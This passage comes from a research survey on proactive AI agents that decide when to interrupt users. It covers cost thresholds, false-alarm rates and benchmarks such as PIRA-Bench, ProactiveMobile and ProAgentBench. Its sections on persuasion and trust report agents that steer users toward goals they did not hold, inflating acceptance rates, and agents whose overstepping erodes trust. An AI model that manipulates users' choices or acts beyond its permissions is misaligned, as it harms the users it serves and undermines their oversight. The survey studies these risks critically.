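| None of these | None | 33% |
| The user is concentrating on something else | A wrong offer costs 4 | 67% |
| The screen has room for the offer | A wrong offer costs 0.5 | 20% |
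| The user is in a hurry | Missing a real need costs 2 | 20% |

LookOut came with default values, but users could enter their own or set the two thresholds directly. It could also do less when its confidence was low. If it couldn't identify the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week, which left the user close to the right place.

### Why an always-on agent needs so few false alarms

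An agent that watches the screen all day must keep deciding whether to speak, act or stay silent, mostly at moments when the user needs nothing. Suppose the user has a real need at 10 of 1,000 moments. The agent catches 85% of these needs, but it also makes a suggestion at 5% of the other moments (its false-alarm rate). It then makes about 8.5 good suggestions and 49.5 bad ones, so about 15% of its suggestions are good (its precision).

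If the agent checks the screen once a minute, those 1,000 moments last almost 17 hours, and the user gets a useless suggestion about every 20 minutes. With the invented values above, the good suggestions add 17 and the bad ones subtract 49.5, so the user would be better off without the agent. The benefit and harm would be equal at 17 false alarms, a rate of about 1.7%.

Now suppose that the user calls the agent 1,000 times by pressing a button, without saying what is wrong, and has a need it can meet on 500 of those occasions. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, the agent makes 425 good suggestions and 25 bad ones, a precision of 94%. The general formula is

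precision = r × n / (r × n + f × (1 − n))

where r is recall, f is the false-alarm rate and n is the share of moments with a need. The odds that a given moment contains a need are 1 to 99 for the always-on agent and even for the one that is called on. To reach the same precision with the same recall, the always-on agent needs a false-alarm rate 99 times lower, or about 0.05%.

Accuracy alone is misleading here, because an agent that never says anything is right at 99% of the 1,000 moments, while the agent in the example is right at 95%. Tang and colleagues therefore want researchers to report how common needs are in their data and how many false interventions the agent makes per hour (about three in this example). Precision measured in a test where needs are common will not hold in a stream where they are rare.

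Horvitz's rule accounts for rare needs as long as p reflects how rare they are. At a probability of 15%, it recommends silence. But p can be wrong if an agent learns it from examples in which the need is more or less common than in actual use. Horvitz first trained LookOut on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. If only one in 20 of a user's messages were relevant, a 69% probability learned from that set would correspond to about 10% in the inbox. LookOut kept learning from the user's own mail, which could reduce this mismatch.

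An agent can also raise the odds by considering fewer moments, as LookOut did by running only when the user opened a message. Suppose a phone agent runs only when a chat message mentions a time and a place, and that this leaves 90 of the 1,000 moments and nine of the ten needs. With the same recall and false-alarm rate at those moments, its precision rises from 15% to 65%. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because the remaining moments without a need are the ones that look most like needs.

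### Waiting, preparing and keeping the user's trust

In the worked example, silence has a value of zero, but a silent agent can still speak later. Horvitz dealt with this by delaying LookOut's offers. He measured how long people read a message before turning to the calendar, found that the time rose with the length of the message and then levelled off, and set LookOut's delay to match.

Tang and colleagues account for delay by including in the value of silence whatever the agent could usefully do later. Suppose the agent may only make offers, and that by evening the chat will have shown whether the friends want a booking. If the agent's belief that they do is 0.69, offering now is worth 1.07. Waiting, and then offering only if they want a table, is worth 0.69 × 2 = 1.38 if the restaurant still has one. Waiting is therefore better if the chance of still finding a table is above 78%. A question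 has a similar value if at least one possible answer would change the agent's belief, its permissions or its later choices.

An agent can also prepare help now and present it later. Oh and colleagues criticise earlier research for focusing instead on whether help is worth an immediate interruption. They distinguish interaction time, when the user is actively working, from sleep time, the inactive periods in between. In their example, an agent notices at nine in the evening that a researcher's paper lacks some experiments and a summary. The researcher is busy and the main experiments are using the processors, so the agent runs the missing ones overnight and presents the summary for review in the morning.

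Deferring a suggestion reduces the harm of a wrong guess. If an unwanted item in a morning list does the user 0.2 units of harm instead of 1, and a correct one still provides 2 units of benefit, the agent should list any item with more than a 9% chance of being wanted. But an offer to book a table is useless in the morning if the last table was taken overnight.

Oh and colleagues make timing one of three objectives for a proactive agent:

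- **Task capability** is the ability to anticipate relevant needs and do the work correctly.
- **Temporal allocation** is the ability to spread computing work over time, according to what resources are free and when the user needs the results.
- **Trust** is the user's confidence in the agent and willingness to rely on it.

They combine the three in a weighted sum:

overall score = w₁ × capability + w₂ × timing + w₃ × trust

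The weights are positive and add up to 1. The sum scores an agent's overall design, so unlike Horvitz's rule, it doesn't determine whether the agent should speak at a particular moment. Strong capability can also make up for weak trust in the sum.

Oh and colleagues want the agent to choose its intervention depth, or how far to go, in each case based on the user's stated preferences, earlier delegation and estimated trust. In their example, a software developer lets the agent edit test code freely but starts reviewing the edits after several errors. The agent should treat this change as a possible sign of lost trust.

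Tang and colleagues set a firmer limit. The agent may ask for a permission it lacks, but it can't act without it, however large the expected benefit. They also exclude any action whose probability of causing severe harm exceeds a fixed threshold. An average can hide such harm because many small gains can outweigh one rare disaster.

Horvitz's rule applies a penalty for each unwanted intervention as it happens, but lost trust also makes later help less valuable. In Oh and colleagues' study with 30 people, trust fell more after an agent overstepped than it recovered once the agent behaved as asked. In *When not to help*, Steyvers and Mayer (2025) model such a loss as a change in the user's engagement, which is a hidden state, so the designer doesn't have to invent a penalty for interrupting.

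Their simulated user makes a series of decisions, which are always correct in familiar situations and correct 30% of the time in unfamiliar ones. The assistant's advice is always right, but the user follows it with a probability that represents engagement. Each unneeded piece of advice cuts this probability by 30%, so five in a row reduce it from 100% to 17%. The probability rises again when advice prevents a mistake or when the user makes a mistake alone.

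In Steyvers and Mayer's model, a planner that gave no advice in familiar situations led to 91% correct decisions over 100 decisions, against 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. But when they set the user's accuracy in familiar situations to only 80%, constant advice was the best policy. They have not tested the model on people, and it leaves out bad advice. A phone agent will sometimes give bad advice, which would presumably reduce engagement faster than redundant advice does.

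### Where the costs and probabilities come from

The rule needs numbers that the agent isn't given. LookOut's users could supply their own, but doing this for every kind of task on a phone would be a lot of work. In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) had a language model estimate the costs and benefits for their desktop assistant GUMBO. They still had to limit it to one suggestion a minute, because the rule evaluates each suggestion in isolation.

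Some errors in these estimates matter more than others. In the restaurant example, the agent needs to know the cancellation terms more precisely than how much an unwanted offer would bother the user. If the cost of an unwanted offer tripled to 3, the threshold for offering would rise only to 60%, so the agent should still offer at a belief of 69%. But if free cancellation reduced the cost of an unwanted booking from 10 to 2, booking would beat offering from 50% upwards, and the agent should book without asking.

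*PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) points out that missing a need does more harm as a deadline approaches, while a false alarm does less harm once the user is visibly stuck. The system it presents, however, treats both harms as constant.

A language model may not apply the costs it is given. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, including Horvitz, 2026) tested six small open models on decisions with stated costs. In one case, unnecessary support for a student costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, so the model should offer support when the probability of dropout is above 100/1,100, or about 9%. When the models answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had given in the same response. The probabilities also shifted when the costs were included,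 although the evidence had not changed.

Yamin and colleagues then withheld one or both costs in half of the cases. The threshold depends on both costs, so a model missing either should identify what is missing and make no decision. When answering directly, the models correctly identified which costs were missing, if any, in only 11% to 43% of cases. The researchers largely fixed this by training one version of each model to check for missing costs and another to decide the complete cases. For five of the six models, the two versions together handled 88% to 99% of cases correctly. Yamin and colleagues describe frontier models as imperfect but fairly coherent decision-makers, so the problem mainly concerns small models, such as those that run on the user's device.

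The probabilities must also be calibrated, meaning that goals the agent rates as 70% likely turn out to be real about 70% of the time. Fu and colleagues show what happens when they aren't. PRISM estimates both the probability that the user needs help and the probability that the user would accept it. It offers help when

P(accept) ≥ F / (F + P(need) × M)

where F is the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed need. If F is 1 and M is 2, a certain need requires a 33% chance of acceptance, and a need with a probability of 10% requires 83%.

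Before Fu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model, its probabilities were poorly calibrated, and this rule achieved an F1 of 0.70 on recorded user activity. A threshold based on the costs alone achieved 0.47, and a simple 50% cut-off achieved 0.81. A carefully derived threshold can therefore do worse than a crude one if the probabilities are poor. After they trained the model to estimate both probabilities and recalibrated them, the full system reached 0.87. Three language models decided the correct answers by vote, and their verdicts matched those of human volunteers on 89% of a sample.

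An error in the estimated probability matters only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of a threshold. To save computing time, Fu and colleagues therefore had the model reason at length only when its quick estimate was close to the threshold, which happened in about 11% of cases. This raised F1 from 0.83 with quick estimates alone to 0.88, and the slowest responses took only slightly longer.

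### When a suggestion changes the goal

Horvitz's formula assumes that the user either has the goal or doesn't, regardless of what the agent does. But two friends who were loosely planning to cook at home may go out because the agent showed them a card offering a restaurant table. In Tang and colleagues' model, the user's goals are part of a state that the agent's actions can change, so a prediction can come true because the agent made it.

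Suppose an agent offers to book a table for 100 users. Thirty already wanted a table and accept, and 14 of the other 70 accept because the offer gave them the idea. The acceptance rate is 44%, above the 33% threshold, but only 30% had the goal beforehand, which is below it. An agent that learns its probabilities from acceptance would treat these offers as justified and make more of them. Tang and colleagues note that persuasive defaults can raise acceptance in this way, and that a high acceptance rate is no substitute for benefit to the user.

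Fu and colleagues' results suggest that users' willingness to accept help does not always match their need for it. PRISM's precision was 46% when its decisions depended only on whether the user would accept help, and 77% when they also depended on whether the user needed it. Fu and colleagues explain that people often accept helpful suggestions that come at a bad time. Language models judged whether users needed help in this test, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

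Some of the 14 persuaded users may not have known that the restaurant fills up and may be glad of the reminder, so it would be wrong to count them all as failures. Others may have spent an evening and some money on a dinner they didn't much want. Neither group planned to book before the offer and both accepted it, so their taps look the same in a log. Tang and colleagues would separate them by whether the user endorses the outcome in the longer run, which the agent cannot observe when the user accepts.

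Experiments can settle part of the question. Tang and colleagues suggest trials, with ethical approval and safeguards, in which the agent randomly speaks or stays silent at suitable moments. Comparing the two groups of moments shows how many bookings the offers caused. Ordinary usage logs may not show this, because an agent that always speaks in a given situation leaves no record of what users do there when it stays silent. Randomisation doesn't show whether the extra bookings were good for users, so the researchers would have to ask them later.

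### When to anticipate and when to wait

The threshold also depends on what the user would do without help. If one of the friends is about to book anyway, a correct offer might be worth only 0.3 instead of 2. The threshold rises to 1/1.3, or 77%, so the agent should stay silent at a belief of 69%. If both friends would otherwise forget until the restaurant was full, missing the need might carry a penalty of 2. The threshold falls to 20%, so the agent should speak even at a belief of 26%.

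Anticipation therefore works best when the user is unlikely to notice the need in time, the opportunity is about to pass, and a wrong guess is easy to dismiss. Waiting is better when the user's next few actions will probably reveal the goal and the agent's help will be just as useful then. It is also better when the user handles this kind of task well alone, as in the familiar situations Steyvers and Mayer describe.

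An agent can be justified in speaking about an unlikely problem if staying silent could do serious harm. If failing to warn about a fraudulent payment is 100 times as harmful as a needless warning, the agent should warn whenever the probability of fraud is above about 1%, even though most of its warnings would then be false. False warnings use up attention that the user will need for the real one, but Fu and colleagues still want hard safety rules so that a comparison of harms never suppresses a critical security warning.

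The decision is hardest when an opportunity is about to pass and a mistake would be difficult to undo. If a restaurant has one table left and keeps the deposit when a booking is cancelled, the user may lose the table if the agent waits, or the deposit if it books without asking. The agent can check the terms, fill in the form and interrupt the user with a single question. If the restaurant will hold a table without a deposit, and the user has already allowed the agent to make reservations it can cancel, the agent can book first and ask afterwards.

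## Tests on recorded screens labelled by annotators

A rule for deciding when to speak depends on an accurate estimate of what the user wants. The easiest way to check such estimates is to test models on recordings. Researchers collect a sequence of screenshots or an activity log, ask annotators what the user would want at that point, and compare each model's predicted intents with the annotators' answers. Researchers can test every model on the same screens without bothering users with bad suggestions. However, the annotators are usually not the people who were using the device.

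### How PIRA-Bench works

Chai and colleagues built PIRA-Bench to test their formula for intent recommendation, using 100 trajectories on phones and desktop computers with about 32 screenshots each. Many of the trajectories interleave several tasks. For example, a user might alternate between a chat about a weekend meal and course materials, and the model should suggest tasks for both. The researchers also inserted noise into every trajectory, such as idle screens, aimless browsing and switches to unrelated apps. Some trajectories contain only noise, and for these the model should suggest nothing.

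Each trajectory comes with three user profiles, which makes 300 cases. In some cases the screenshots alone reveal the goal, but in others the answer depends on the profile, as when a wealthy user and a student view the same property listings. A profile can also rule out every task that the screens suggest.

Three annotators separately wrote down the intents they inferred from the screenshots and the profile. Chai and colleagues kept an intent if at least two annotators had named it. A model judge, Gemini-3-flash, then decides which of a tested model's predictions match one of these intents in meaning and suit the profile.

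Suppose the annotators agreed on two intents, booking a table and adding the dinner to the calendar. A model suggests booking a table, ordering flowers and checking the weather. Its precision is one third, its recall is one half, and its F1 is 0.4. PIRA-Bench averages F1 over all the cases with at least one agreed intent. In the remaining cases every suggestion is a false alarm, so the benchmark counts them. If a model makes n false alarms per case on average, then

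noise score = 1 / (1 + ln(1 + n))

final score = average F1 × noise score

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A model that makes no suggestions when there is nothing to do gets a noise score of 1. One false alarm per case lowers the score to 0.59, but going from eight to nine lowers it only from 0.313 to 0.303. A model that never suggests anything gets a noise score of 1 and an F1 of zero, so its final score is zero.

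The logarithm makes noise scores hard to interpret. Solving the formula for n turns them back into false alarms:

n = e^(1 / noise score − 1) − 1

A noise score of 50.36%, for example, means about 1.7 false alarms in each case where the user needed nothing.

### Keeping track of interleaved tasks

Chai and colleagues tested each model in two ways. In the naive method, the model receives a window of ten screenshots and makes predictions only at the end. It has no separate place to record a task that the user has left and may return to.

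Their own method, the Proactive Intent Recommendation Framework (PIRF), works through the trajectory one screenshot at a time. It requires no extra training. At each step, the model receives the new screenshot, the ten most recent frames with its reasoning about them, the user profile and a list of the intents it has recorded so far. It then chooses one of four actions:

- CREATE adds an intent when the user seems to have started something new.
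- UPDATE refines the current intent as the screen reveals more about it.
- RESUME switches back to an intent that the user had set aside.
- IDLE leaves the list alone because the screen is noise.

At every step the model must also check whether the user has changed or abandoned any listed intent, and delete any that no longer apply. The table covers seven invented screens from the example of the two friends' dinner.

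| What is on the screen | Action | Intents on the list afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The phone's home screen | IDLE | None |
| A friend proposes dinner on Saturday | CREATE | Arrange a dinner on Saturday |
| The friends agree on a restaurant and seven o'clock | UPDATE | Book a table for two on Saturday at 7 pm |
| Lecture slides | CREATE | Book a table; summarise the slides |
| A feed of short videos | IDLE | Book a table; summarise the slides |
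| The chat again, with nothing new | RESUME | Book a table; summarise the slides |
| The friend writes that she has phoned and reserved a table | CREATE, and delete the booking | Summarise the slides; add the dinner to the calendar |

Deletion works only if the evidence appears on the screen. If the friend had phoned the restaurant without mentioning it in the chat, the booking would have stayed on the list and the agent would have offered to make it again. The list also lacks the probabilities that Horvitz's rule would need.

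### Models find most intents but suggest too much

Chai and colleagues ran four models with both methods and had people do the same task. All figures in the table are percentages except the false-alarm figures, which come from inverting the noise score.

| Model | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Noise score | False alarms per case with no need | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | Naive | 48.57 | 69.97 | 45.08 | 49.61 | 1.8 | 22.36 |
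| GPT-5.2 | Naive | 31.95 | 83.37 | 40.75 | 31.31 | 8.0 | 12.76 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | Naive | 40.47 | 69.36 | 46.58 | 45.46 | 2.3 | 21.18 |
| Seed-1.8 | Naive | 43.53 | 68.74 | 47.68 | 48.85 | 1.8 | 23.29 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | PIRF | 53.05 | 78.97 | 56.58 | 45.39 | 2.3 | 25.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | PIRF | 50.52 | 84.54 | 54.68 | 43.90 | 2.6 | 24.00 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | PIRF | 42.07 | 70.21 | 49.87 | 47.60 | 2.0 | 23.73 |
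| Seed-1.8 | PIRF | 51.82 | 72.67 | 55.71 | 50.36 | 1.7 | 28.05 |
| People | – | 98.76 | 89.67 | 93.89 | 96.23 | 0.04 | 90.35 |

Without PIRF, GPT-5.2 found 83% of the agreed intents, the highest recall of the four models, but only 32% of its suggestions were right. When the user needed nothing, it still made about eight suggestions per case. Chai and colleagues call this behaviour "trigger-happy". PIRF cut these false alarms to 2.6 per case, raised the model's precision to 51% and slightly improved its recall.

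PIRF improved every model's final score, but it also raised Gemini-3.1-Pro's false alarms from about 1.8 to 2.3 per case. That model's final score improved only because it did better when there was an intent to find. The false alarms may have increased because PIRF requires a decision at every screenshot, which gives the model more chances to record an intent that isn't there.

Seed-1.8 with PIRF had the best final score among the models, 28.05, compared with 90.35 for people. It raised 1.7 false alarms per case. With 32 screenshots per trajectory, that is one for every 19 screens, which is too many to support Chai and colleagues' statement that it "rarely hallucinates during noise". People raised about one for every 800 screens, although they took 15 to 20 times as long as the models.

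Most of the gap between Seed-1.8 and humans comes from the model's lack of restraint. Its final score would rise to about 54 with the human noise score and its own F1, but only to about 47 with the human F1 and its own noise score. Its F1 was also lower mainly because of low precision, which was 47 points below the human level, while its recall was 17 points below.

Chai and colleagues then removed the inserted noise from the trajectories that contained a task and ran PIRF again. GPT-5.2's precision was 92.23% without the noise and 50.52% with it. The noise lowered the other three models' precision by 31 to 40 points. It hardly changed their recall, except that Gemini-3.1-Pro's was about five points higher with the noise. So the models could usually recognise a task when every screen was relevant, and most of their errors came from treating irrelevant screens as evidence of a task.

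However, the researchers chose how much noise to include, and the final score does not depend on how common the pure-noise cases are. The score therefore cannot be used to estimate what share of suggestions would be wrong over a day of ordinary use, when needs are much rarer. It also cannot be used to calculate false alarms per hour, because the benchmark measures trajectories in screenshots, not minutes.

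### What newer models changed

Newer versions have replaced all four models, but nobody appears to have published PIRA-Bench scores for the newer versions. Two other benchmarks have results for models from the first half of 2026, and both also show how much a score depends on what the benchmark counts as success.

*Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ProactiveBench, which uses text instead of screenshots. Monitoring software recorded people's typing, mouse use, clipboard contents and browsing, and a language model turned the records into short descriptions of events. The test set has 233 of these events. GPT-4o generated the 6,790 training events by simulating both a user doing invented jobs in coding, writing and daily life and the computer's responses.

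At each event, the tested model suggests a task or stays silent, and a judge model decides whether the user would accept the response. Lu and colleagues trained the judge on 1,640 examples that annotators had labelled by majority vote. Fine-tuning the small model Qwen2-7B on the synthetic events raised its F1 from 60.74% to 66.47%, slightly above GPT-4o's 64.60%. The fine-tuned model had a recall of 100% and a precision just under 50%, so about half of its suggestions were unwanted.

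The perfect recall is weak evidence of good suggestions, because recall on this benchmark falls only when a model makes no suggestion while the user needs help. A model that makes a suggestion at every event gets 100%, however poor its suggestions are. Allowing GPT-4o to make three suggestions at once raised its F1 to 77.72%, because the judge accepted the whole set if any one of them was acceptable. The score does not account for the time the user would spend reading the other two.

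Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, ran the same test on 14 models. GPT-5.4 reached about 73% unaided. The researchers then added a small network that represents the user's session as a graph linking each event to the files, apps and web pages involved. The network estimates the probability that help is warranted at the current event and which of those items matter. The language model runs only if that probability is at least 50%, and it receives the list of relevant items. With the network, all 14 models improved, by 16.7 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest F1 at 79.86%.

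Better timing accounted for little of this. When Liu and colleagues ran the language model at every event but still gave it the relevant items, average F1 fell by only 3.2 points. When they kept the timing but replaced the items with random ones, it fell by 8.6 points. Prompt wording also mattered. Qwen3-8B scored about 26% with the benchmark's original prompt and 55% with a version of the new prompt that used nothing from the network. A model can therefore get a higher F1 on ProactiveBench by making more specific suggestions, without learning when to stay silent.

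*ProactiveMobile* (Kong, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark developed at the phone maker Xiaomi, separates these abilities more clearly. It requires a model to produce commands that a phone could execute. Each case includes a user profile, the device's state, outside information such as the weather, and the user's recent behaviour, as screenshots or text. In the main example, a user who likes the air conditioning at 23 °C has complained online about the heat and is almost home. The correct response is to turn on the air conditioner with the user's usual settings.

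The test set has 3,660 cases, and the model can choose from 63 functions. Kong and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for assuming that each situation has one correct suggestion, so they accept up to three. A prediction succeeds only if it would do the same thing, with the same settings, as one of the accepted answers. They separately report the false alarm rate, which is the share of cases needing no action in which the model acted anyway.

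In Kong and colleagues' published results, a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on similar cases succeeded 20.82% of the time, compared with 17.02% for OpenAI's o1 and 11.37% for GPT-5. *Perceive Before Reasoning* later ran the test on newer models and its own two-stage system. All figures below are percentages.

| Model | Success, all cases | False alarms, all cases | Success, screenshots | False alarms, screenshots |
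|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trained model (7B) | 20.82 | 13.76 | 15.61 | 23.91 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 18.03 | 61.11 | 9.33 | 76.47 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.24 | 26.11 | 15.83 | 41.03 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33.69 | 23.84 | 18.40 | 33.48 |
| Newer trained model (9B) | 34.56 | 13.49 | 14.85 | 18.54 |
| Two-stage system (9B) | 41.15 | 7.21 | 17.19 | 17.99 |

Replacing the original model with a newer one raised the success rate by almost 14 points but did not change the false-alarm rate. The two-stage system reduced the false-alarm rate to 7.21%. It uses a small network to decide whether to run the large model, which was also trained with a penalty for acting when it should not. Without that training stage the rate was 15.56%, and without the small network it was 10.38%. The 7.21% rate is still about four times the break-even rate in the earlier example of an always-on agent.

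Reducing false alarms can also reduce useful help. In an early version of their results, Kong and colleagues trained one model to output only commands, and it acted in every case where it should have done nothing. Training it to also write a recommendation to the user cut these false alarms to 15%, with a success rate of 19%. Adding a reasoning step cut false alarms to 2% but lowered the success rate to 7%.

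None of the models did well on screenshots. GPT-5.5 chose the right functions in 40% of the screenshot cases, but got both the functions and the details right in only 18%. With text descriptions, it scored 55% and 49%. The model often identified the right kind of help but failed to extract the exact time, place or setting from the images. The screenshot results are the relevant ones for a GUI agent, and the 41% overall rate does not show how low they are. The text cases may also be unusually easy, because a language model wrote the descriptions from the users' commands and probably included the relevant details.

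### When models miss the need

The opposite error is the main one in *GUIDE*, which tests whether models can recognise that someone needs help with a task already under way. Fifty-four novices recorded 120 sessions, totalling 67.5 hours, in ten programs such as Photoshop, PowerPoint and Excel. They spent at least 20 minutes on each open-ended task and thought aloud as they worked. Gemini-2.5-Pro drafted labels mainly from the narration, and people checked them. The tested models receive 32 frames from each clip, without the narration.

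The benchmark has three parts. In the first, the model assigns the clip to one of nine states, such as exploring options, debugging or frustration. The best of eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 44.6% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. In the second, the model picks the user's immediate goal from four options, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 again did best, with 71.4%. In the third, the model decides whether the user needs help and, if so, which of four kinds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right kind in 55.0% of cases.

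The user needed help in 66% of the clips, so a model that always answered yes would have been right 66% of the time. Only Gemini-2.5-Pro did better, at 69.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 88% of the time when it said help was needed, but it found only 9% of the cases where the user needed help. The models often mistook frustration and debugging for purposeful work or exploration, and overlooked signs such as hesitation and repeated clicks.

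These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the contrast with PIRA-Bench suggests that models do not offer help too readily in every setting. In PIRA-Bench, the model has to list tasks the user might want, which encourages suggestions, and a chat about dinner contains words that point to a task. In *GUIDE*, the model has to judge from someone's movements in an image editor whether they are stuck. An agent could therefore suggest too many bookings and still fail to detect that its user cannot find a menu.

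Telling the models which of the nine states the user was in raised GPT-4o's F1 for detecting needs from 48% to 90%. A deployed agent may not achieve the same score, because it would have to infer the state itself, and even the best model did that correctly less than half the time. States such as "frustration" and "seeking external help" are also close to being the answer, and the labels for states and needs were both based partly on the same narration.

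The models also improved as they saw more of each clip, but by the end a stuck user may have solved the problem or given up.

### What annotator agreement can and cannot show

When two people separately infer the same intent from a recording, the screens evidently contain enough evidence for an ordinary observer to infer it. If GPT-5.2 suggests eight tasks for a recording where no two of three people agreed on even one, the model is very probably at fault. The comparison between clean and noisy trajectories is also fairly reliable, because the agreed intents stay the same and only the irrelevant screens change.

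Agreement does not show that the user wanted the task. If the two friends plan to walk into the restaurant without a booking, all three annotators may still write "book a table", and a model that suggests it gets full marks. The annotators see only what the model sees, so they don't know about a phone call, a conversation in the kitchen or a habit missing from the profile. The human score of 90.35 has the same limitation, because it measures how well people predict what other observers will infer.

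The two-of-three rule also tends to remove less obvious needs. If each annotator independently has a probability q of thinking of an intent, the chance that at least two of them name it is

3q² − 2q³

For an obvious intent with q = 0.8, this is 90%. With q = 0.3 it is only 22%, so a model that suggests such an intent will usually be marked wrong, even if the user would have been grateful. The needs most worth anticipating are those that users have not noticed, and these probably have a low q too.

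For much of this data, no user exists who could say whether a predicted goal is right. Chai and colleagues pair every recording with three different profiles, at most one of which can describe the person who made it. In ProactiveMobile, the screenshots come from recordings of people carrying out set commands, and language models invented the profiles and circumstances around them. Six models then proposed 30 possible intents for each case, and another model reduced these to three. Thirty annotators checked the results over four months, at a cost of $210,000. They could correct implausible cases, but the benchmark was unlikely to include a need that none of the six models had proposed. Yan and colleagues also used automated generation to assemble a much larger benchmark, with 72,511 intentions across 52 apps. More cases make the scores more precise, but they don't make them a better measure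 of how well an agent predicts what real users want.

The labelling procedure can also produce high agreement. When three people answer a yes-or-no question, at least two always agree, so a majority rule excludes nothing. The rule can exclude items only when annotators write their own answers, as in PIRA-Bench, or choose from more than two options. People who check a draft may also accept labels they would not have chosen. Two annotators agreed on 96.1% of the behaviour labels in *GUIDE*, but they started from Gemini-2.5-Pro's draft. However, the reviewers did discard about a fifth of the drafted help labels.

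The narration gives *GUIDE* an advantage over the other benchmarks. When a novice says that she can't find the layer mask, nobody has to guess what the problem is. But people can only voice difficulties they have noticed. Narration also reveals less about whether they want to be interrupted, since someone who wonders aloud how to align two objects may prefer to work it out alone.

A model judge can introduce errors. Lu and colleagues compared their trained judge with other models, including GPT-4o, on a sample labelled by annotators. GPT-4o accepted every unneeded suggestion, while the trained judge rejected them all and reached an overall F1 of 91.80% against the annotators' labels. Kong and colleagues found that their judge, Gemini-2.5-Pro, matched human experts 98% of the time. Chai and colleagues report no such check for their judge, Gemini-3-flash, so their F1 scores are less certain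 than their noise scores, which require only a count of the suggestions made when there was nothing to suggest.

A model can therefore be rewarded for suggesting a booking that nobody wanted, or penalised for a good idea that occurred to only one annotator. Seed-1.8's score of 28.05 could overstate or understate how often its suggestions would help someone. To find out, researchers would have to ask the people in the recordings or, as *ProAgentBench* does, compare the predictions with what users did next.

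## Tests against what users did next

Researchers can avoid relying on annotators by checking a model's predictions against what users did next. They record ordinary phone or computer use, show the model the record up to a certain moment, and compare its prediction of what comes next with the rest of the record. If the two friends planned to walk into the restaurant without a booking, the record contains no booking, and a model that predicts one is wrong, even if the guess was plausible.

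The studies use different evidence of what the user wanted. *ProAgentBench* counts a need whenever someone turned to a chatbot. In *FingerTip 20K*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people write down what they were about to do on their phones. Yan and colleagues used logs in which participants stated their intention each time they switched apps. *PersonalAlign* looks for routines in the FingerTip records. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) predict people's next actions from weeks of phone screenshots.

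| Study | People | Real record | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ProAgentBench* | Mostly students | Over 500 hours of computer use | Whether the user needs a chatbot's help, and what kind |
| *FingerTip 20K* | 95 | 21,437 tasks in 506 phone apps | The task the user is about to do |
| Yan and colleagues | 90 | 13,149 stated intentions | The user's next intention |
| *PersonalAlign* | 91 | 215 routine tasks and 100 moments with no need | Whether to suggest something, and what |
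| Shaikh and colleagues | 20 | 1.9 million phone screenshots | The next eight actions |

### When people turn to a chatbot

*ProAgentBench* divides its recordings into 28,528 events, starting a new one when the user switches applications. A language model identified 7,222 of these, about 25%, as chatbot use. In more than half of the chatbot events, the user was looking something up or asking a factual question.

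The tested models receive the last five minutes of activity and the text on the current screen. They must decide whether the user needs help now and, if so, which of 16 kinds. The user needs help in half of the test moments, so the false-alarm rates in the table can be calculated from the published precision and recall. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate | Right kind of help |
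|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.4 | 60.8 | 81.1 | 52 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.3 | 55.5 | 93.4 | 75 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3 | 54.7 | 85.7 | 71 | 32.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.9 | 52.7 | 96.2 | 86 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 53.0 | 51.6 | 97.0 | 91 | 37.1 |

A model that always answered yes would be right half the time and have an F1 of 67%. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-VL-Plus did little better, with F1 scores of 68% and 67%. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best accuracy, but it too would have offered help at about half the moments when the user did not seek any.

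Prompting the models to reason step by step did not reliably help. In one case, a user was browsing with several tabs open and needed no help. One model predicted this correctly when it answered directly, but when it reasoned first, it predicted that the user needed help because so many tabs might cause information overload. Screenshots did not reliably help either. Qwen3-VL-Plus was right 50.6% of the time with the image and 53.0% with only the extracted text.

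The strongest models available in late 2026 are much more capable than these and may be better at choosing when to act. But training on real user behaviour greatly improved a small model.

### Real and simulated examples

The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 741 examples from their recordings, which raised its accuracy at deciding when to help from 57.3% to 74.0%. The same number of examples written by a language model raised it to only 62.1%. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 63.5% with the real examples and to 54.8% with the synthetic ones.

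Llama improved mostly by raising fewer false alarms. Its recall barely changed, but its precision rose from 54.7% to 71.2%, which means that its false-alarm rate fell from 71% to between 35% and 40%. Part of the advantage of real examples may arise because they come from the same collection as the test, so they would also teach a model how this particular group of users works.

One thing the simulated data lacked was realistic timing. *ProAgentBench* measures how unevenly requests for help are spread, using the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the gaps between them:

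burstiness = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

Requests at perfectly regular intervals score −1, and requests at random moments score about 0. Real chatbot use scored 0.787, so the standard deviation of the gaps between requests was more than eight times their mean. People asked several things in quick succession and then nothing for a long time. When a language model decided at the same candidate moments whether a user would ask for help, the score was 0.166. An agent trained on these simulated requests would learn to predict needs at a fairly steady rate. With real users, it should predict more needs soon after a request and long periods with none.

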